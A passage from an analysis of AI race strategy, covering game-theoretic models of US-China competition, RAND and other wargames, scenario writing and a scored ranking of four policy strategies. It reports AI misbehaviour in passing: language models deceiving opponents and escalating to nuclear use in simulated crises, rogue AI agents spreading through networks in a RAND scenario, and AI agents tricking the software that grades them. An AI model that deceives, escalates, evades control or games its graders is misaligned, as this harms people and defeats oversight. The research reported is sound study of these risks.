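At the lower risk, the game is a **prisoner's dilemma**. Each state does better by racing, whatever its rival does. It gets 7 rather than 4 if the rival holds back, and −5 rather than −12 if the rival races. Both states therefore race and get −5, although both would have got 4 by holding back. Promises to hold back don't help, because each state would gain by breaking its own.

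At the higher risk, the race is a **coordination game**, which Katzke and Futerman call a trust dilemma. Neither state wants to race alone, because that gives it a payoff of −2, compared with 4 if both hold back. But a state that expects its rival to race will race too, because its payoff is −15 if both race and −18 if only its rival does. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, and the outcome depends on what each state expects of the other.

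The threshold does not depend on L, the harm to a state from losing the race, so the prospect of losing to China, however terrible, gives the United States no reason to race if China is holding back. But a larger L means a state must be more confident that its rival will hold back before it does so itself. In the coordination game above, where L is 10, restraint is the better choice if the rival is more than 33% likely to restrain itself. If L is 40, that probability must be above 73%.

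*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a blog post, uses nearly the same game but gives mutual restraint no value of its own. The threshold is then V/(V + C). A government that thinks catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good should stop wanting to race alone once the risk reaches 10%, and one that thinks it is 99 times as bad should stop at 1%. AI company heads Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have publicly put the risk at 10% or more, while their counterparts Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis have said that it is not zero. The post concludes that, given the AI companies' own views of the risk, the incentives should allow cooperation with China.

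The game changes again if two racers are much more dangerous than one. With r1 at 20% and r2 at 40%, mutual racing has a payoff of −20, which is worse than being the only one to hold back, so both states hold back without having to trust each other. With r1 at 5% and r2 at 30%, each state wants to race only if the other holds back. Game theorists call this "chicken", and the advantage goes to the state that first convinces the other that it will never stop.

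### Stopping a lone racer

In the prisoner's dilemma above, a state gains 3 by racing alone (7 instead of 4). Its rival can remove that gain by having a high enough chance of stopping the racer. If a stopped racer gets 0 and the chance of being stopped is q, racing alone yields 7(1 − q) on average, which is less than 4 when q is above 3/7, or about 43%.

Inspectors or saboteurs therefore don't have to be certain of success, but the combined chance that a rival detects the race, decides to act and succeeds must reach 43%. If each step has an 80% chance, the combined chance is 51%, which is enough. At 70% each, it is 34%, which is too low. A penalty lowers the threshold, to 25% if a stopped racer ends up with a payoff of −5.

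This calculation applies to both sabotage and treaty enforcement. It makes both look better than they are, because it assumes that the racer is stopped before it causes a catastrophe and that stopping it doesn't start a war. It also shows only that mutual restraint is stable once it exists. If each state already expects the other to race without being stopped, both may keep racing.

### The number of rivals and what they know

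In the two-state game, racing carries a fixed risk. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) instead lets each team choose how careful to be. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level, from 0 to 1, is the probability that its AI works as intended instead of causing a disaster. Enmity measures how much a team minds a rival's safe victory, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster).

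The table applies their formulas to an example in which each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2.

| Probability of disaster | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

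More teams and more enmity make disaster more likely, and so, more surprisingly, does information about other teams' capabilities. When every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader takes only as much care as its lead over the second team allows, because each precaution uses up some of that lead. At full enmity, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3 and so runs a 70% risk of disaster. A leader that is 1 or more ahead takes every precaution.

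Adding teams can, however, make the race safer if teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. In that case, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win. The zeros in the first column hold only if teams don't know even their own capability. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the truth in 2013, when nobody knew how hard AI would be to build, but it is much less true now that anyone can look up the leading models' scores.

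*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) shows that the result about information depends on the strong assumption that the team with the highest score always wins. The paper adds a measure of how decisive the race is. With a decisiveness of 1, a state half a point ahead wins 62% of the time, and at 10 it wins more than 99% of the time.

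They find that public information makes the race safer than private information does, unless the race is highly decisive. States that learn they are close may cut corners, but states that learn they are far apart may relax, and the second effect is larger when a small lead doesn't guarantee victory. They also find that a race is more dangerous when the loser's carelessness can cause a disaster too, because each state then benefits less from its own caution.

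The openness in Sarah Kreps's proposal of a fast but open race should help if AI improves gradually and luck plays a large part. But if a lead of a few weeks could start an intelligence explosion that leaves others unable to catch up, two nearly level rivals might learn from published test results exactly how little time they have for safety. The leading American companies are nearly level now, so the value of openness depends heavily on whether such an explosion is possible.

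### Leaders and laggards

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, studies the state that is behind in a race. Both states learn more about a technology over time, and each can deploy it now or wait until it understands the risks better. A laggard that is far behind, or not very hostile, waits unless it catches up. A hostile laggard that is fairly close behind deploys early, because cutting corners is its only chance of winning. If that laggard catches up, the shared risk falls.

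In the same model, making a technology safer can increase the total risk, because a state may then deploy a version it would otherwise have considered too dangerous. For example, a better method for controlling AI agents could lead a government to automate its AI research a year earlier. The effect disappears once the technology is safe enough. A government shouldn't count the whole improvement in safety as a reduction in risk, but this is no reason to stop safety research.

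*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) asks when a moratorium would be in each state's own interest. In the model, a state that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, while a state that pauses and still wins has none. The table applies the paper's formulas to a winner-takes-all race that the better-placed state usually wins. The clear leader would win 88% of the time if both states made the same choice.

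| Outcome | Cost of catastrophe relative to the value of a safe win: level rivals | The same: one clear leader |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | Below 1.6 | Below 1.4 |
| Leader pauses, laggard races | Does not occur | 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Either both pause or both race | 1.6 to 8.9 | Does not occur |
| Both pause | Above 8.9 | Above 3.6 |

When rivals are evenly matched, trust determines the outcome across a wide range of conditions. If one state is clearly ahead, the outcome depends on how much the laggard fears catastrophe. The leader has little to gain from taking risks, so the laggard is the one that needs convincing of the danger. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), which used human players, also suggests that the danger comes from laggards.

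Roussel and colleagues find that a smaller prize for winning and more doubt about whether superintelligence is possible each make a pause easier to sustain. They also think the fear needed for a pause is growing, citing open letters, opinion polls and the safety institutes that governments have founded since 2023. Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Their evidence shows that more people are worried, but it is a weak guide to how the leaders of the United States and China would weigh a catastrophe against victory, which the model depends on.

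A leader could also persuade the laggard not to pursue one dangerous technology by sharing other discoveries in return. *The IAEA Solution* models this bargain and finds that it needs no outside enforcer, because each side would lose by breaking it. When being ahead is very valuable, though, the bargain works only for some sizes of gap between the two.

### Races that last for many rounds

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) is RAND's main contribution to this literature. In its model, two countries each choose a baseline or an accelerated pace, and exactly one eventually builds AGI. If either accelerates, both suffer a shared loss.

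Despite the title, the game is a prisoner's dilemma only if the extra chance of coming first, multiplied by the advantage of first place over second, is greater than the shared cost. Suppose accelerating alone raises a country's chance of coming first from 50% to 70%, and first place is worth 10 more than second. The expected gain is 0.2 × 10 = 2, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma if the shared cost is below 2 and a coordination game if it is above 2.

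Abraham and colleagues then let the countries choose again each round until AGI arrives, earning income from ordinary AI in the meantime. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in a round, one unit of net gain from accelerating is worth only 0.11 units of this income (0.1/0.9). At 50%, the same gain is worth a full unit. Cooperation is therefore easier to sustain while AGI seems far away, as long as the countries earn more from ordinary AI by going steadily.

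The threat that both countries will accelerate permanently if one cheats also gives each a reason to comply, provided that the other would notice the cheating. This implies that leaders are most likely to take the danger seriously when AGI is close, which is when an agreement is hardest to keep.

Root (2026) reaches a gloomier conclusion in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*. In his basic game, the United States and China would see the most economic growth if they cooperated, but each does better by sabotaging the other, so both choose sabotage. Adding "wonder weapons" from AGI breakthroughs, repeated play or the possibility of striking first makes the rivalry worse. The prospects improve only when he adds accumulating dangers to both countries, such as misuse, misalignment and proliferation. These could give them a reason to cooperate on stopping the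 spread of dangerous AI.

The two RAND models differ on whether repeated interaction helps. It helps if a country can see cheating, punish it and expect the relationship to continue, but it can do harm if each round gives a country another chance to build up a lead or weaken its rival. Which effect is stronger probably depends on how quickly an advantage in AI grows, and neither model settles that.

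Two papers by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh examine how quickly rivals notice each other's choices. Both papers model companies, though Fudenberg and Koh think the results may apply to the United States and China. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), each company advances until it stops for good, and every advance risks a disaster that ends both companies' profits. If each company sees immediately when the other stops, the race ends at a definite point, because a company that stops there knows its rival will see this and prefer to stop too.

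If each company is slow to learn that the other has stopped, both may race until disaster strikes, because neither expects the other to respond in time if it stops. If each thinks its rival is quite likely to be a fanatic who will never stop, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With moderate trust, stopping immediately and racing to disaster are both possible. Faster detection can then make things worse by tempting each company to wait for the other to stop first, though very fast detection removes this problem.

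The later paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), lets companies slow down and speed up again. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and the danger depends on how far the best AI is ahead of that research. Only racing is stable at low levels of danger, both racing and pacing are stable at intermediate levels, and only pacing is stable at high levels. Faster safety research favours pacing, but even very fast research does not rule out a race. If companies can hide new capabilities for a while, pacing is harder to sustain, because a company that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

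These results give some support to Irving's case for a temporary pause by one company. They also show that the pause works only if competitors see it quickly, believe it, and already think the danger is high.

### What the models imply for the four strategies

Most of these modellers did not set out to compare government strategies, so the entries in the table are inferences from their results.

| Model | Light-touch regulation | State-led project | Threat of sabotage | Coordinated halt |
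|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Many teams that know each other's scores cut corners | Merging teams at home helps; more enmity abroad hurts | The spying it needs may speed up a close race | Less enmity helps |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | Openness helps unless small leads are decisive | Riskier if the prize goes to whoever is slightly ahead | Spying helps unless small leads are decisive | Inspections help on the same condition |
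| *Safety Not Guaranteed* | Safety research may bring earlier deployment | A hostile rival close behind takes more risks | Holding back only the laggard may make it gamble | Letting a hostile laggard catch up may help |
| Roussel and colleagues | Level rivals race unless they trust each other | A clear leader can afford to pause | A smaller prize for winning makes pausing easier | Stable if both fear catastrophe enough |
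| Abraham and colleagues | Nothing coordinates the countries | Reasonable only if the prize outweighs the shared cost | Punishment works if cheating is visible | Needs verification and a shared view of the risk |
| Root | Rivalry continues | Wonder weapons add instability | Both sides actually carry out sabotage | Possible once shared dangers build up |
| Fudenberg and Koh, both papers | Companies may slow down by themselves if danger is high and visible | Secrecy makes pacing harder | Slow detection is fatal | Needs trust and fast detection |

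No strategy does well in every row, but the models conflict less than their titles suggest. Racing is not the best choice in any of them for a state that believes the shared risk is high enough and trusts its rival to hold back. The disagreement over whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma is mostly about the size of that risk.

In the models, a state-led project helps only if it merges careless domestic teams or has a lead long enough for it to be careful. A project with a lead of a few months gets neither benefit in full, because it would still face a capable and probably more hostile rival.

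Root's basic game is a problem for supporters of MAIM, who expect the threat of sabotage to be enough to deter racing. In Root's game, both sides carry out the sabotage and end up worse off. The two-state game shows how the threat could work, but only if a state sabotages a rival that races and leaves alone one that holds back. A state that expects sabotage whatever it does has no reason to hold back.

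The models also differ on the effects of Plan A's open research, which lets laggards catch up. *Safety Not Guaranteed* suggests this could calm a hostile laggard. In *Racing to the Precipice*, the danger is greatest when many well-informed teams are at nearly the same level. Plan A's shared ceiling is meant to stop anyone from racing, but if it failed, the world would face the most dangerous case in Armstrong and colleagues' table.

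These models represent a full ban less well than any other option. In the models by Abraham et al. and Roussel et al., a country that holds back builds the technology more carefully but can still be first, which resembles a slowdown. Under the agreement that MIRI proposes, nobody would win for decades, so the value of restraint would depend on how much people missed the benefits of advanced AI.

### What the models leave out

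Companies do most of the racing, and they have less to lose than countries do. Suppose a company stands to gain the same 10 from winning and 4 from restraint, but can lose only 10, which is everything it owns. Its threshold is (10 − 4)/(10 + 10), or 30%, so it would race at three times the risk that would stop a government. Abraham and colleagues assume that countries steer their companies, but governments mostly don't do so under light-touch regulation. A government might therefore sincerely promise restraint that its companies did not intend to show.

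Companies could also help sustain an agreement. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military AI visibly different from civilian AI, for example through distinct hardware. Companies would join to keep access to profitable markets. None of the two-player games can represent such an arrangement.

**Domestic politics** changes the payoffs because leaders' interests can differ from their country's. A president who will leave office before the benefits of restraint arrive might value them at 1 instead of 4, which raises the threshold from 10% to 15%. A reader of *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* suggests that an ageing leader may hope superintelligence will cure ageing in time to save them, and so value winning far more than most citizens do.

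**Misperceived risk** can cause a race that one side doesn't want. Suppose American leaders believe the higher risks in the worked example and Chinese leaders believe the lower ones. China races because, at the risks its leaders believe, racing is always better. The United States would prefer mutual restraint but expects China to race, so it races too. The same thing happens with the countries reversed. Convincing one government of the danger is therefore not enough to prevent a race, and a convinced government has good reason to share its evidence with its rival.

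**Repeated bargaining** offers a way to avoid a race that is missing from models with a single choice between racing and restraint. In the same example, China gains 3 by racing alone, and the United States expects to lose 19 if both race instead of holding back (−15 instead of 4). The United States could offer China chips, medical discoveries or trade worth slightly more than 3 and still be much better off than in a race. It would have to deliver them in instalments, since China could take a single payment and then race. Real negotiators make such offers all the time, but among the models here only *The IAEA Solution* is built around one.

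## Testing strategies in games and written scenarios

People playing governments in a game can do things that formal models usually leave out, such as misreading a message or abandoning the plan. Writing a scenario tests a strategy in a similar way, because the writer has to decide what every party does next. Either method can show that a strategy has a fault before a government relies on that strategy.

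### Setting up a test

To test the threat of sabotage, a designer first writes the starting conditions: the date, what each country's AI can do, and what each government knows about the others. For example, American intelligence might believe with moderate confidence that a Chinese project has just automated its AI research, a step the United States has said it will not tolerate.

The teams need conflicting aims. The president's team wants to stop the project without a war. The Chinese team wants to finish it, or to win large concessions for giving it up. A third team plays an American company that wants government money and may exaggerate the danger to get it. If everyone wanted the best for the world, the game would not show most of the ways the plan could fail.

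Other groups play the same game with one assumption changed. For example, the Chinese project might be 39 weeks from superintelligence in one version and six weeks in the other. If the intelligence reports also differed, nobody could tell which change had affected the players.

Even a well-controlled comparison needs many runs. Suppose six groups play each version, and four attack under the short deadline but only two under the long one. If six of the twelve groups would have attacked under either deadline, random assignment would still produce a gap at least this large 57% of the time. With 60 groups playing each version and the same proportions, chance would be a very unlikely explanation.

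Finally, observers record when someone departs from the plan, why, and what information they asked for beforehand. Tantalus, a game its designers describe in War on the Rocks, has a useful way to record departures caused by threats. Players choose an action and only then receive any threats from other players, so researchers know what each player originally intended to do. The designers treat games as laboratories and collect large datasets from them, but most games about AI are much smaller.

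### RAND's Day After exercises

In RAND's Day After AGI exercises, 10 to 16 people spend two hours discussing a crisis set 12 to 18 months ahead. They usually play the senior officials who advise the American president, and a facilitator plays the national security adviser. A second turn changes the crisis, usually for the worse. According to *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), notetakers record which questions the decisions depended on and what the players wished they had. RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* reports that researchers had used the same method to study nuclear proliferation before they ran an exercise on information warfare six times in 1995.

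By October 2025, the team had run 52 exercises on nine scenarios, including Two Moonshots, Cyber Surprise and Robot Insurgency, according to Girven, who works on the project. The exercises took more than 1,400 player hours, which comes to about 13 people per exercise.

The Two Moonshots scenario comes closest to testing the choice between racing and restraint. Six groups of players learned that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company said it had crossed a threshold that amounted to AGI and asked for government support. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that players often recommended investment and looser energy regulation, and looked for ways to give companies access to government data, including some classified data.

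Players disagreed about how to respond. Those who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even if it meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American AI or hold back China's. Those who put safety first were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China.

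None of them had a good way to check whether the Chinese timetable was realistic, whether the company really had AGI, or whether being first would bring a lasting advantage. The choice between a state-led project and an agreement may therefore depend on a technical judgement that the government cannot make quickly. The exercise also favoured competition, because China was racing from the start and there was no Chinese team to offer a deal.

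Robot Insurgency shows how much a government's response to an attack can depend on knowing who is responsible. Four groups of players faced a cyberattack that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, with no clear culprit. A week later in the story, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and were spreading through computer systems around the world. Players wanted different responses to China and to a rogue AI, and a government could hardly carry out both. They said that an attack by China would be an act of war and would require moves to preempt Chinese action elsewhere, for example around Taiwan. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's help at once to lock down networks.

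The players wanted to be able to identify the attacker quickly, shut down particular machines, and talk to China through a back channel. The United States and China have since announced a channel for AI incidents, which may meet the last of these needs.

Two other sets of exercises dealt with misuse. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises with 119 participants. In the scenario, an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic while several governments and other groups try to acquire similar weapons. Participants disagreed about whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people likely to misuse them. Their highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning, which a country could build under any of the four strategies.

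In table-top exercises, groups of 15 to 20 senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France played cabinet members whose government had backed FlowGPT, an AI model that criminals were now using for cyberattacks. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) found that acting against the developer was difficult because it meant admitting a failure of governance and harming a national asset. Officials also had to rely on the developer's own account of the risks. A state-led project that favours a national champion would have the same problem.

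The second turn introduced an equally capable open-weight rival with few safeguards. The officials lost their leverage over FlowGPT's developer, because restricting one company's service would no longer keep the capability from criminals.

RAND has also looked at economic disruption, which none of the four dangers covers. In *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios*, Sytsma and colleagues (November 2026) combined findings from 26 games played by people from government, business and civil society between April 2025 and May 2026. They concluded that the economic and social disruption from AGI could outpace every tool the government now has. In nearly every game, players warned that whole categories of workers could lose their jobs faster than existing safety nets could handle. This is good evidence that people in these fields see a gap in the safety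 net, but weak evidence about how many jobs AGI would replace, since the scenarios assumed severe disruption from the start.

### Intelligence Rising

In Intelligence Rising, other players decide what the rival does, whereas in RAND's exercises the designers do. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025) describes the game, which a group of academics has been developing since 2019. Four teams usually play, representing governments such as the United States and China and companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek. They use cards and dice, and a full game takes four to five hours. The designers tried a shorter version but found that it did not work well. They also made an online version, but its players tended to lose interest or answer their email.

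Across many games, the designers saw a race generally develop between the companies. The companies stressed safety when they talked to governments but often gave it low priority internally. Governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes took military action to stop the leader from deploying transformative AI. The designers have become more worried about such military action. Chip supply disruptions slowed AI without stopping it and made relations between the players less stable.

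These results count against two strategies. Light-touch regulation depends on companies being as careful in private as they are in public. The threat of sabotage is supposed to deter governments from racing, but in these games the teams raced and then sometimes fought. However, players don't face the consequences of a war, so they may start one more readily than a real cabinet would. The designers also built the game around a race and want it to raise awareness of catastrophic risks, so the race itself is less surprising than governments' use of force.

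Ross Gruetzemacher, one of the designers, told Axios that the race is very sensitive to changes of power in the United States. A government can sometimes still put safety first if it treats safety as part of national security. But a strategy must survive elections, and a halt that needs decades of American support would have to last through several changes of president. Few games are long enough to test this.

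### Language models as heads of state

Human players are expensive, and senior officials rarely have four hours to spare for a game. Researchers have started using language models instead. These models can play the same crisis thousands of times with one detail changed.

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play opponents in nuclear crises lasting more than 300 turns in total. According to a summary in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), the models reasoned about their opponents' thinking and used deception, and each had its own style of play. All three readily crossed nuclear thresholds. Rivera and colleagues had found that several earlier models tended to escalate. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China, and found that the models could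 be more aggressive than the experts and that changes to the scenario affected the models considerably.

In *AI as Strategist*, Mazarr (2026) had Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini respond to one another's moves. Even models that recognised the risk of escalation could get drawn into a spiral of moves and countermoves. Mazarr calls this evidence anecdotal because it comes from a few scenarios and models. The wider worry is that governments might hand so much of their strategy to AI that people could no longer follow what was happening.

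All this is direct evidence about what might happen if governments relied on such models for advice or decisions. A government that planned to do so should first test its model in many simulated crises. It would have to repeat the tests with each new model, since the models in Payne's study are already well behind the current best.

The simulations provide much weaker evidence about human governments. No government has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, despite several severe crises, so models that use them readily match the historical record poorly. Unlike a government, a model doesn't risk losing cities or elections. It learned about crises from text, including thrillers and strategy manuals as well as records of real negotiations. Its choices may also depend on the wording of the prompt. Payne ran every simulation in English, and *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*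 asks whether prompts in another language could make models more restrained.

Running more games does not remove these problems. A thousand games between copies of the same model can show a lot about how that model behaves, but they are not a sample of world leaders. Researchers could make the simulations more informative by starting with a game that people have already played. If changing the deadline affected models and people in the same way, the models might be useful for deciding which other changes to test on people.

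### Scenario scrutiny

The AI Futures Project recommends testing policies with "scenario scrutiny", which needs no players. A policy's supporters try to write a detailed, plausible, year-by-year story in which the policy succeeds. If they cannot do so without unlikely events or unpleasant side effects, the policy is weaker than it seemed.

For example, a scenario could test a rule that an outside auditor must approve every new frontier model before its release. It could start in January 2028, when the rule takes effect. In March, an auditor rejects an American company's model because it is too good at breaking into networks. In June, a Chinese company publishes an open-weight model with the same skill. The writer then has to decide whether the American company may release its model after all. If the company may release it, the rule has delayed the release by three months, and the writer has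 to explain what hospitals and power companies did in that time. If the model stays blocked, American customers start using the Chinese one, and the writer has to explain why Congress keeps the rule.

Neither answer proves the rule is bad, and three months might be worth having. But someone who only wrote "independent audits before release" would never have had to choose.

According to the AI Futures Project, most AI policy proposals fail this test, and few people try it because they would expose problems with their own ideas. Scrutinising a rival's proposal takes a lot of work and wins few arguments. The project applied the test to its own plan in *AI 2040*, which predicts what would happen if governments adopted the plan, but not that they will adopt it. The scenario's detail has already helped critics. Tom Davidson could calculate how dangerous a collapse of the deal would be only because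 the scenario gave figures for compute growth.

A writer who sets out to describe success will usually find a way to reach it. *AI 2040* tests whether success can be described in detail, which is a lower standard than showing that it is likely. In a good companion exercise, an opponent of the same policy would write the most plausible story in which it fails.

Other scenarios start from the state of the world instead of a policy. RAND's *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025) describes eight futures. In "Cold War 2", many developers build AGI, which strengthens America's rivals, especially China. In "The New '90s", development is centralised and the United States pulls ahead. In "The Corked Bottle", the world stops developing AGI after a large-scale malfunction.

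Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Advanced AI*, wrote five scenarios for the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank. The scenarios differ mainly in how fast AI improves and how many developers control the best systems, and each has more than one ending. In "The Plateau", progress stalls and a leading company makes a last, enormous training run. If the run disappoints, investors leave, but people keep using cheap, helpful AI. If it succeeds, another company publishes a similar model with safeguards, outsiders remove the safeguards within weeks, and a wave of automated cyberattacks follows.

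| | *AI 2040* | RAND's eight futures | Centre for Future Generations' five scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A policy the writers recommend | Possible effects of AGI on world power | Different speeds and concentrations of AI development |
| Main question | What has to happen for the policy to succeed? | Which countries gain or lose? | What would policymakers have to deal with? |
| Most useful for | Finding gaps in one plan | Checking a strategy when the expected winner changes | Checking whether a strategy needs AI to be fast or slow |

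A government could use all three together. One considering a national project could write out how the project would succeed, then test the plan in "Cold War 2", where the lead it relies on never appears. A supporter of a halt could ask why governments would act before a disaster, when in "The Corked Bottle" they act after one.

### How far to trust the results

The players in these games are few and far from typical. The four Robot Insurgency groups had 50 members in total, of whom 33 were analysts from RAND or elsewhere. In one group, nine of the 12 members were junior analysts. Many of the officials came because they worked on AI or had shown an interest in it, so they may have taken the danger more seriously than their colleagues would. Games in which Americans advise an American president also cannot show how Chinese leaders would react.

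Designers influence the results as well. In a two-turn exercise with a fixed script, the crisis gets worse even if the players make good decisions in the first turn. Smith and colleagues also made small changes to their scenario between runs, which is a sensible way to improve an exercise but makes the runs harder to compare.

Another problem is that vivid detail makes a scenario seem more likely, although each added detail should make it less likely. In 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would be suspended. The second group gave the higher probability, although both events together cannot be more likely than the suspension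 alone. If a scenario contains twenty developments, each 95% likely given the ones before it, the chance that everything happens as written is only 36% (0.95^20). The policy might still succeed in some other way.

Parts of a written scenario are easier to check against events than a game about superintelligence, which nobody can yet compare with a real crisis. In "The Plateau", AI progress had stalled and investment was drying up by late 2026, but the best models actually kept improving quickly. The scenario also had AI systems learning to trick the software that graded them, which OpenAI has since reported in its own agents. Özcan and colleagues did not present the scenario as a forecast, so the stall that didn't happen is not a mistake, but a government should now give less weight to that future.

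These weaknesses matter much less when a game is used to find problems in a plan than when it is used to estimate probabilities or compare strategies. If a player finds a loophole in a treaty, the loophole exists even if the player was a junior analyst who played unusually well. A single game can also show that two agencies have incompatible plans, that nobody has the authority to shut down a data centre, or that a rival could respond in a way the planners had missed. It cannot establish that governments would attack 30% of the time, or that a halt is safer than a national project.

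Even a list of missing capabilities needs some care, since players can ask for anything without giving anything up, and most people in a crisis would like more information. A designer could give players a fixed budget and make them choose between, say, identifying attackers faster and having backup systems for hospitals.

As another check, Smith and colleagues suggest rerunning the scenario with players who can quickly identify the source of the attack. If the players still want to confront China after learning that a rogue AI is responsible, poor attribution was not the main problem.

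## Combining the assessments into a ranking

A strategy can do well on one danger and badly on another, so ranking the four strategies requires combining their ratings. Barnett and Scher rate every strategy on every danger, using their own judgement and relying mainly on the general description of each scenario. They do not add up the ratings. The totals below count Low as 1, Mid as 2 and High as 3.

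| Strategy | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid | 5 |
| Threat of sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid | 8 |
| Light-touch regulation | High | High | Mid | Mid | 10 |
| State-led project | High | Low | High | High | 10 |

### What the totals hide

The tie for last place depends on the arbitrary choice to place Mid exactly halfway between Low and High. Light-touch regulation has two High ratings and two Mid ratings, while the state-led project has three High and one Low, for a total of 10. Light-touch regulation would score 9 and look safer than the project if Mid counted as 1.5, but would score 11 and look more dangerous if Mid counted as 2.5.

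Adding the scores also assumes that the four dangers matter equally, and that facing two of them is twice as bad as facing one. If loss of control and war each had an independent 50% chance of destroying civilisation, the chance of at least one doing so would be 75%, not 100%. A third High rating should therefore count for less than the first, which helps the project a little.

A government could break the tie with another criterion, such as economic benefit, which would favour light-touch regulation. *Decision Rules*, a set of course notes on policy analysis, describes this method and its weakness. The analyst applies the extra criterion only after eliminating some options. If economic benefit matters enough to separate the last two strategies, it should also have counted against the halt.

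### Ranking without numbers

Some conclusions don't need a scale. One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. Wellman's *Formulation of Tradeoffs in Planning Under Uncertainty* (1988) describes a program that used qualitative relations to rule out dominated plans in a medical example.

On Barnett and Scher's ratings, the halt dominates the other three strategies, so it ranks first however the risks are weighted. The threat of sabotage also dominates a state-led project, because it has lower ratings for loss of control and lock-in and the same ratings for misuse and war. Anyone who accepts these ratings should therefore prefer the threat to the project, whichever risk concerns them most.

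The weights affect only where light-touch regulation ranks. It is two levels worse than the project on misuse and one level better on both war and lock-in. On the 1-to-3 scale, the project is therefore safer if the weight on misuse is greater than the average of the weights on war and lock-in. Light-touch regulation ranks above the threat of sabotage only if the weight on war is greater than the weight on loss of control plus twice the weight on misuse.

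The ratings are debatable. The halt's misuse rating could be Mid, because open-weight models are already in circulation, and its lock-in rating could be High, because it leaves power with two governments. The next table changes the halt's rating for one danger at a time. The third column shows how much of the total weight that danger would need before another strategy ranked above the halt, if the other three dangers shared the rest equally.

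| Change to the halt's rating | Which strategies it still dominates | Weight needed to displace it |
|---|---|---|
| War rises to Mid | All three | None is enough |
| Misuse rises to Mid | Light-touch regulation | Over 50% on misuse (threat of sabotage leads) |
| Lock-in rises to High | State-led project | Over 50% on lock-in (threat of sabotage leads) |
| War rises to High | State-led project and threat of sabotage | Over 57% on war (light-touch regulation leads) |

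The halt easily loses its dominance but keeps first place unless one danger gets more than half the weight. Changing several ratings at once matters more. If the halt's ratings for misuse, war and lock-in all rose by one level, its total would be 8, equal to that of the threat of sabotage. But the threat's Low rating for misuse is also doubtful, and raising it to High would bring the threat's total to 10.

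People who don't expect superintelligence for a long time will reject the High ratings for loss of control. But if every strategy were rated Low for that danger, the halt would still come first with 5, followed by the threat of sabotage with 7 and the other two with 8 each. A sceptic's strongest objection is therefore that the table doesn't count the harm of delaying AI's benefits. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a blog post that takes seriously the case for slowing down, accepts that people who don't expect superintelligence soon should oppose anything like Plan A.

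The right weights may also depend on who is choosing. RAND's *The Strategist's Dilemma* treats national duties as legitimate. An American president who gives weight to those duties might care less about lock-in under American leadership than an Indian prime minister would.

### Allowing for failure

The halt's ratings assume that it succeeds. Suppose a failed halt scores 11, a little worse than light-touch regulation, because the failure has destroyed trust. If the chance of success is *p*, the average score from attempting a halt is 5*p* + 11(1 − *p*), or 11 − 6*p*. That is better than the threat of sabotage, which scores 8, only if *p* is above 1/2. It is better than light-touch regulation or a state-led project, which both score 10, if *p* is above 1/6.

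This comparison unfairly favors the threat of sabotage by assuming that the threat always works. If it works with probability *q*, and a failed threat also leads to a world scoring 11, its average score is 11 − 3*q*. The halt is then the better attempt whenever *p* is more than half of *q*. For example, a halt with a 35% chance of success would be better than a threat with a 60% chance.

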